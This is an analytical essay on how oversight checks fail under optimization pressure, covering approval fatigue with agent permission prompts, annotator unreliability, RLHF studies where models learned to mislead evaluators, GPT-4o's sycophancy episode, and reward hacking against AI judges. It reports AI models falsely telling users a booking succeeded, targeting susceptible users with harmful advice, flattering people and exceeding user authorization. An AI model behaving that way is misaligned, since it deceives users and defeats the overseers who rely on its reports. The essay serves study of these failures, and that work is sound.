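Anthropic was comparing the testers with "auto mode", a product it was promoting in which a model reviews each command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. But clearly dangerous commands are an easy test, and an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that result and warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

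Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they read plans and form opinions about them. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, since a user can reject a plan simply because they want something else.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off its approval prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

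### Habituation and rare targets

People respond less and less to a signal that repeatedly proves meaningless, which psychologists call habituation. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, compares approval prompts to hospital alarms. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less diligent after weeks of false alarms, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve an agent's actions to go from good to poor "pretty quickly". This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's study.

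Unlike tiredness, habituation doesn't go away with sleep. A reviewer who has learned from 500 harmless prompts to expect harmless ones will still expect them the next morning. Anthropic reports no results for testers who came back after a rest, so its study can't separate the two effects.

Even an alert reviewer who is trying to make as few mistakes as possible will miss most bad items if they are rare enough. Suppose each command gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Safe commands average 0 on this scale and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of all commands is dangerous, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by blocking everything above

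1 + ½ log((1 − p)/p).

Below that level, a command is more likely to be safe than dangerous.

| Dangerous commands | Block above | Share of dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.10 | 46% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.95 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.45 | 0.7% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling safe from dangerous in every row. (The 17% matches Anthropic's figure only by coincidence.) Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in people who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

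The calculation treats a missed danger and a needless block as equally bad. A reviewer who thinks a missed danger is 49 times worse would still catch 84% of dangerous commands when one command in 50 is dangerous. Testers with nothing at stake had little reason to weigh missed dangers so heavily. A developer has more reason, but feels the burden of each interruption immediately, while the danger almost never materializes.

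### How firmly annotators hold their preferences

The people who compare answers for RLHF often have to choose between two answers when neither is clearly better, which is a different problem from looking for a rare danger.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well such annotators know their own choices. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant was then shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

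Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected to any at the time. So the share of swaps that went unnoticed is probably lower than 91%.

Wu's experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, which is worrying for any process that relies on their explanations. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, so it doesn't establish Wu's conclusion that RLHF rests on preferences people make up as they go along. Unlike the experiment, an ordinary RLHF project doesn't swap the answers, and it records the choice before asking for any explanation.

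A simpler result from the same experiment says more about the choices. The participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time. If one answer in each pair really is better, and both sets of annotators pick it independently with the same probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 56.1% then means q is about 67%. The people who built the dataset agreed with its annotators 63% of the time, which would put q at about 75%.

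A reward model can average out many such errors if they are random. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% that were most clear-cut left it largely intact. Annotators' mistakes probably fall mainly on the close pairs, so a test with random errors understates the harm they do.

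Developers often screen annotators with attention checks, which catch only the most obvious carelessness. *RSI Arena* (2026) asked visitors to a conference and a website to vote on pairs of AI answers. Some pairs included an off-topic answer as a check, which voters could spot at a glance, and they passed 100 times out of 102. But 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes (23%) were discarded because they were noisy or cast too fast for the voter to have read both answers.

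### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training a model to win approval affects people's judgement of its answers. They compared the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. So the evaluators had to search for the relevant part, and it was tempting to use the model's argument to find it.

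In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own. A much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether the program was actually correct.

Wen and colleagues screened all the evaluators in a training round and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered it.

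During RLHF, Wen and colleagues used automated rewards instead of human judges. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on about 39,000 general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI answers. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

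| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

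Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a few gullible people. On the programs, evaluators also spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

The model's errors changed after RLHF. Before, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the quotes and statistics it invented were more plausible. Its programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program from after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full tests but every test the evaluator tried.

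The search ran against stand-ins for human judges, and its results also got past people, so this is an example of transfer. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less.

### The missing story

A flaw in the experiment makes the passage results much harder to interpret. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented at the same conference a year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were given none of the passage.

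For most questions, therefore, the model could not learn to give correct answers and the reward models could not identify them, so training could only teach the model to sound right. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and a prompt that let it reason first. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared in this run. But the reward still rose while accuracy hardly moved, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

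*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that developers without the computing power of the leading companies commonly cut off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. The second point fairly describes much human review, but their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention either choice.

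The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, but the critics said they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

Nobody has repeated the human evaluation. The critics measured how often the retrained model was right, but not how often people accepted its wrong answers. In their corrected version, wrong answers fell from 51% of the total to 28%. If the false acceptance rate still rose from 41% to 65%, as it did in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 21% to 18%. Evaluators would accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but they would be much more likely to miss each one.

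The evaluators' false acceptance rates are still real measurements of human judgment. They show what can happen when a model has no better way to earn approval than sounding right. They don't measure how often models are in that position in ordinary training, and the critics' evidence suggests that a model that can give correct answers mostly learns to give them.

Wen and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. More capable models can answer these questions correctly, which leaves less reason to mislead, but the same problem could return when work is too hard for the model and too long for the reviewer to check. The evaluators also failed because they lacked time rather than ability, since people without a time limit had worked out the correct answers to the passage questions in the first place.

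*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models' language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for user satisfaction. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. Other kinds of misleading language increased by about 4%.

### When users give the reward

Chatbot users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down if they feel like it, but unlike paid evaluators, they aren't instructed to look for errors. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

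The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

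OpenAI believes that several changes together caused the problem and weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did alone. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to collect approval was bound to do well on it. The experts used a different standard, and only they noticed anything wrong before the release.

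Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to manipulate real ones. A language model played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings and started another round.

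Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot already had safety training. In one setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

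Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background and gave everyone else appropriate answers. This would barely show in average ratings, and the trained model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A phishing attacker also needs only the few employees who click, but the chatbot can tell in advance which users are susceptible.

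The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and Williams and colleagues wrote scenarios in which they expected trouble. They also see a reason for optimism about paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Carroll, who led this study with Williams, is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues. Those critics accept that training on users' feedback has already caused trouble in real products, but doubt that the same has been shown for annotators' feedback.

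### Picking the version that voters like best

Chatbot Arena, which supplied the preferences for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, also publishes a leaderboard that AI companies care about. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

Companies can enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under false names, and they don't have to publish the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4, which is best-of-27 selection with the public as the judge.

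Some of the winner's lead in such a contest is luck. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. An extra 20 points would move a model up several places on the leaderboard, but would correspond to an increase from 50% to about 53% of the votes in a direct contest.

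Singh and colleagues also ran simulations in which the gain was larger, up to about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena's *Our response* objected that they had chosen the spread between the variants arbitrarily. By Arena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and this gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, but it marks a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

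Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck, but not a lead that comes from voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally in their own tests, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap is more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find such a model. Whether it is right depends on voters having good reasons for their preference.

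Meta's Llama 4 is a doubtful case. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had 27 private variants before it published a model that took second place. Arena's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The ordinary version, which Meta had released to the public, came 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

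The fall from 2nd to 32nd shows how much a company can gain by fitting a model to the voters, but not how many of the resulting votes were mistakes. Voters may like lists and bold type because these make an answer easier to use. When Li et al. adjusted the Arena's ranking for length and formatting in 2024, the order of the models changed. But as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out, the adjustment could not establish whether style had misled voters or indicated a better answer. Nobody knows the right answer to most requests on the site, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate.

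*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the Arena's records to argue that people's standards have risen. Many of the Arena's models are fixed versions, and voters don't know which model they are judging, so if one of these models loses favour, the cause can't be a change in the model or its reputation. If the argument is right, Arena voters are not quite a fixed check, and a style that won votes in 2024 may win fewer now. But a voter who expects more from an answer isn't necessarily better at noticing false claims in it.

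## How fast each check failed, and how far the rates carry over to AI training

The checks described so far lasted anywhere from no time at all to several years. The table puts them on one scale. An empty cell means nobody measured the figure.

| Check | Time to defeat | Tries | Feedback | Refreshed? | Bad items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy CAPTCHA | At most 2 years | Unlimited practice puzzles | Correct answers | No | 83–92% |
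| Yahoo, second CAPTCHA | At most 5 months | 2,500 labelled puzzles | Correct answers | No | 46% |
| Microsoft CAPTCHA with arcs | At most about 3 years | 100 sample puzzles | None | Yes | About 61% (estimated) |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | At most 2 years | | Accept or reject | Yes, afterwards | 71% |
| Spam filters attacked in an experiment | | 3,083–68,987 test messages | Accept or reject | No | 50% of spam they used to block |
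| SpamAssassin, 2002 release | About 2 years | | A score for every draft | No | 93% of the newly dominant type |
| Hospital employees, fake emails | Failed from the start | 10 lures | Click or no click | Attempted, with little effect | 2–31% per lure |
| Upworthy readers, headlines | | About 4 versions per test | Click rate | Not deliberately | |
| Testers approving an AI agent's commands | Failed from the start | No search | None | No | 83–95% |
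| Evaluators judging answers after RLHF | | | Graded score from a stand-in | No | 48–70%, up from 30–47% |
| GPT-4o mini judging medical and science answers | | About 610,000 answers | Graded score | No | About 80% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. For the attacked spam filters, for example, 50% is the target the experimenters set.

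The figures for GPT-4o mini are calculated from results for the largest model that Yang and colleagues trained. The 600 training steps went through the questions about 1.3 times. The science set has 29,418 questions, so each step used about 64. The model wrote 16 answers to each of these, or roughly 610,000 answers over the 600 steps. By the end, the stronger judge rejected 51.3% of the medical criteria. GPT-4o mini had accepted most of those (41.5% of all criteria), so its false acceptance rate was 81%. The same calculation for science gives 80%.

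GPT-4o mini makes fewer such mistakes on answers that were not optimized against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on answers a model gave before training, and it wrongly accepted 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. The models, questions and reference judges were different, so the comparison with 41.5% is loose, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training caused much of the failure.

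### Why tries and feedback matter more than years

The same number of tries can take seconds or months, so how long a check lasts depends mainly on how fast an attacker can try and when someone starts. The arcs in Microsoft's CAPTCHA lasted up to three years, but Yan and El Ahmad needed only 100 sample puzzles to work out how to remove them.

Sending more messages helps a search only if the messages differ and the sender uses the results. UC San Diego Health sent more than 100,000 fake emails but used only ten lures, so the emails amount to ten tries.

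Better feedback also reduces the work needed for each success. Against the maximum entropy spam filter, it cut the number of words a spammer had to add from 149 to as few as nine.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the strength of the feedback directly. They trained a small language model against an AI judge and added a hidden bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also scored the answers without the bonus to see whether they were really improving. In one setting on health questions, the model began to exploit a favoured phrase at about training step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

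Even with the same bonus, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing seemed to depend mainly on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. The model exploited features with a ratio near 1 by step 116. Where the ratio was about 0.55, ordinary training worked against the feature, and exploitation began only after step 450. A count of tries can therefore show roughly how large a search is needed, but the number can vary about sevenfold depending on the flaw.

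### How many outputs a training run tries

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) breaks down the number of outputs that a run generates as

outputs = questions per step × outputs per question × steps,

where a step is one update of the model. The most useful public figures come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained two reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and their format. The other, R1, also learned from a reward model for helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of its final stage.

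| Run | Outputs per step | Steps | Total outputs | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, preference training | 32 × 16 = 512 | 400 | Up to 204,800 | Reward models and rules |
| R1-Zero | 32 × 16 = 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | Rules |
| Small model, maths | 128 × 8 = 1,024 | 460 | 471,000 | Correct answers |

The small maths run comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with 768 outputs per step, so several hundred to a thousand outputs per step seems common, at least in published work. Preference training can also be larger than R1's. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million prompts for RLHF, and one pass through it would produce at least that many scored outputs.

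R1's preference training can be converted into the accept-or-reject tries of a spammer in three steps:

1. *Count the outputs that received a preference score.* The maximum is 204,800, if DeepSeek kept the batch size from the earlier stage. The same steps also included maths and programming questions that rules could grade. If those made up half of the total, the number falls to 102,400.
2. *Decide what the search has to find.* If a trick works on almost any question, such as flattering the user, every output in the run is a try. A false claim that convinces the judge on only one question gets just 16 tries each time that question comes up, although *BroRL* (2025) raised this number to 512 in its experiments.
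3. *Allow for the richer feedback.* Sixteen scores put 16 outputs in order, and there are 16! possible orders, so the ranking can carry up to 44 bits, or 2.8 bits per output. An accept-or-reject answer carries at most 1 bit, and only 0.08 bits if the check accepts 1% of items. One scored output could therefore be worth anything from about one try to 34.

For a general trick, this gives a range of about 100,000 to 7 million tries. The top of the range is unlikely because the training algorithm uses only part of the information in a ranking. Near-identical outputs could push the true figure below 100,000. The low end is still higher than the 62,000–69,000 test messages Lowd and Meek's spammers needed to find the best words.

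R1-Zero generated its 5.3 million outputs in about 198 hours, or 27,000 an hour. At that pace, R1's preference training would have taken less than eight hours. A reward model can score more attempts in a working day than a careful spammer would send in an entire search for good words.

Quality stopped improving after a similar number of outputs in two experiments. Yang and colleagues' largest model peaked after about 205,000 answers on science and 245,000 on medicine. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models, each on a separate half of their preference data. When they optimized a language model against the first, its gains stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 samples. DeepSeek also limited preference training to about 200,000 outputs because it had found that more could lead to reward hacking. The models, judges and tasks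 differed, so the similarity of these numbers may be partly luck, but a few hundred thousand outputs is the best available estimate of when the scores from a fixed judge of this kind stop tracking quality.

### How few of the judgements come from people

The 66,000 comparisons behind R1's helpfulness score came from another model, DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

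*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 100,000–500,000 human comparisons for a reward model and estimates that each costs $2–5. These are rules of thumb, not figures from a particular run, but they show why developers use stand-ins for human judges. At those prices, pairing off the 204,800 outputs of R1's preference training for people to judge would cost roughly $200,000–500,000. DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1 cost $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and the preparation of training data.

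Developers do update their judges between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that companies using RLHF in commercial systems repeatedly update their preference data and reward models. It doesn't say how often, and neither do the technical reports discussed here. DeepSeek said it avoided reward models for reasoning tasks partly because retraining them takes resources and adds complexity, which suggests that retraining during a run was not routine there in 2025.

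The company's newer system is harder to classify as a fixed check, because its judge changes during training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also acts as the judge for tasks that rules can't grade, following written criteria, and training improves its judging along with its answers. This takes only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", so the judge changes mostly without new evidence of what people think, and a mistake that the model makes both as writer and as judge could persist.

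### Developers own both sides

Unlike a mail provider, which cannot make spammers stop, an AI developer controls both the model and the judge and can end the search at any time, as DeepSeek did with its 400-step limit. The histories therefore don't show that a trained model must end up exploiting its judge as thoroughly as spammers exploited an old filter.

To stop in time, though, the developer has to notice the problem, and the developer can't see it from the judge's score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or very near the end. But in the two runs with a weak judge, a panel of three leading models found that quality had peaked around the middle. DeepSeek could see the problem because its model did worse on programming tasks, where a program either works or fails, while the reward rose. For advice or essays, a developer won't know to stop until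 some independent measure of quality shows a decline.

### Training has no intent to deceive

Spammers and phishers try to get bad items through, whereas a training algorithm only makes high-scoring outputs more common. This difference matters little when the flaw is simple. In six of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the model learned to exploit the planted bonus, although its instructions didn't mention it.

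Heavy reinforcement learning also seems to make models more prone to exploiting flaws in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often AI agents took illegitimate shortcuts in tasks involving tools. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. It was 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8% for its reasoning model o1. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, and the benchmark doesn't measure attempts to win human approval.

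Intent helps an attacker find unusual tricks. In two settings the model never exploited the bonus, and Wang and colleagues think this was because it produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus. One of these features was wishing the reader well in answers to ordinary instructions. A spammer who suspected that good wishes helped messages pass a filter could test the idea with one message. So the histories may overstate how quickly training finds rare tricks, but they are still a reasonable guide to common ones such as padding and flattery, where dense, graded feedback makes up for the lack of intent. Most of this difference between human attackers and training would disappear if a model deliberately manipulated its judge.

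### Most outputs start out acceptable

Every spam message is bad before the search begins, so the spammer can only make progress by making the filter fail more often. A language model usually starts with decent answers, and early training against a judge improves them. Wang and colleagues' tests on separate benchmarks show that the effect of further training depends on the judge's flaws.

| Training questions | Score before training | After training, no planted flaw | After training, flaw exploited |
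|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7–27.3 |
| Health | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1–44.4 |

Of the six models that exploited a flaw, four ended up worse than before training and two were slightly better. All six did worse than a model trained without the planted flaw.

The false acceptance rates in the first table therefore don't predict how many bad answers a chatbot will give. Bad answers may also become rarer. But anyone who relies on the judge to catch the remaining ones is worse off, and reviewers have less reason to suspect a bad answer as the model's average answer improves.

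### CAPTCHAs fell largely to general progress

Since about 2014, most CAPTCHA breaks have relied on general-purpose image and speech recognition. The years they took therefore reflect the progress of AI, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how fast a search against a particular judge succeeds. The estimate of a few hundred thousand outputs comes instead from training runs that lasted hours or days, during which neither the judge nor the available technology changed.

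Greater ability also made little difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. For medical questions scored by the weak judge, they tracked the criteria that the judge newly accepted as met during each model's training. The panel unanimously rejected about 39% of these verdicts at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. All three models were small by 2026 standards.

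Progress in AI can also strengthen the checks used in training, because a developer can replace an AI judge with a better one, whereas CAPTCHA designers could not improve human eyesight. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15–28% of newly accepted criteria, with no upward trend. How long CAPTCHAs lasted is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI judge will last. It is a better guide for checks that depend on unaided people, whose abilities stay much the same while the models improve.

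### Published breaks overstate failure

Researchers rarely publish attacks that didn't work, which tends to make checks look weaker than they are. For CAPTCHAs, this bias is probably modest, since the 2011 study of popular websites broke 13 of 15 schemes, and criminals keep some breaks secret, which makes CAPTCHAs look stronger than they are.

The AI experiments are more open to this criticism. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini because it was cheap enough to score every answer, and their stronger judge cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the same model as an example of a weak judge. A company that can afford a better judge should expect slower failure than these experiments show. Still, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the same pattern of rising scores and falling quality in models trained for counselling and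 creative writing against fixed reward models. DeepSeek also reported the pattern in its own training, which it had no obvious reason to make look bad.

A strong judge can also work from the wrong criteria. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, a model was trained with the stronger judge. AI judges that followed the written criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without the criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Better judges may therefore delay failures caused by weak judging without preventing those caused by wrong criteria. The published experiments don't show how quickly checks usually fail at leading AI companies.

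### A leaky check can still be useful

Spam filters let some spam through every day, but email would be much worse without them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* regards 68–75% accuracy as good for a reward model, even though a reward model in that range gets at least a quarter of comparisons wrong. AI models trained with such reward models have still improved a great deal, so a high false acceptance rate alone is no reason to give up on learning from human approval.

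The harm from a leak depends on what gets through and how far it spreads. A spam message that gets past one person's filter reaches one inbox, and it may have to be changed to get past the next person's. When training teaches a model a bad habit, every copy of the model has it. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot, a habit that appeared in one conversation in a thousand would affect 500,000 people a week. A company might accept that rate of mild flattery until the next update, but the same rate could be far too high for errors by an agent that can delete files or move money.

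## What slows the decline

A developer can slow the decline by searching less or by changing the check. Searching less leaves every flaw in place, so it only delays the check's failure. Changing the check can remove flaws, but the new version may have others.

| Measure | What happens to the check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New human judgements | The reward model changes, but the people behind it don't | Paying for labels |
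| Early stopping and KL limits | Stays fixed | Improvements the model could still have made |
| True answers on some questions | Changes on those questions | Finding questions with known answers |
| Correcting a known bias | Changes in one respect | Testing for new biases |
| Better-equipped judges | Changes | Reviewers' time, and the assistant's own mistakes |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Stays fixed, but the model learns how reliable it is | Describing each judge accurately |
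| Approving each step in advance | Stays fixed, but later results no longer count | Good strategies that reviewers can't foresee |

### New judgements on the model's own answers

A reward model makes many of its mistakes on optimized answers because it was trained on so few of them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by having crowdworkers compare answers from the best model so far. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then a new language model, and repeated the process. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the model at once.

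More data would help even without refreshing, so the researchers also compared two models trained on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from models that had not been through RLHF. The other had about 15,000 of these comparisons, plus about 15,000 comparisons of answers chosen by best-of-n and 15,000 of answers from RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. At $2–5 per comparison, 15,000 new comparisons would cost $30,000–75,000.

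Better answers are also harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons in the original data but only 67% of those involving RLHF models.

New judgements help only if they contain information the earlier ones lacked. At one stage, many of Bai and colleagues' models answered almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Crowdworkers testing for harm had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so their choices showed what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this.

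Refreshing the reward model also does not correct evaluators' own mistakes. If evaluators prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, a refreshed model will predict that preference more accurately, and the search will find more answers that exploit it.

### How often is often enough

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how quickly a reward model goes out of date. It covers 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with annotators on batches of comparisons from late 2024, where guessing would score 50%.

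| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the next batch than on its own. The September model did no worse on December's comparisons than on October's, so its accuracy fell at the first change of data and then stayed level. By this test, monthly refreshing was too slow. But seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, so even a partly outdated reward model can still guide useful training.

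A developer can easily miss the benefit of a refresh by testing it on noisy labels. Nie and colleagues found that training a reward model raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but hardly changed its accuracy of about 59% on pairs labelled by one annotator.

Meta's annotators judged how engaging the answers were, so refreshing the check kept it up to date on engagement but not on truth. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a standard maths test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta started from.

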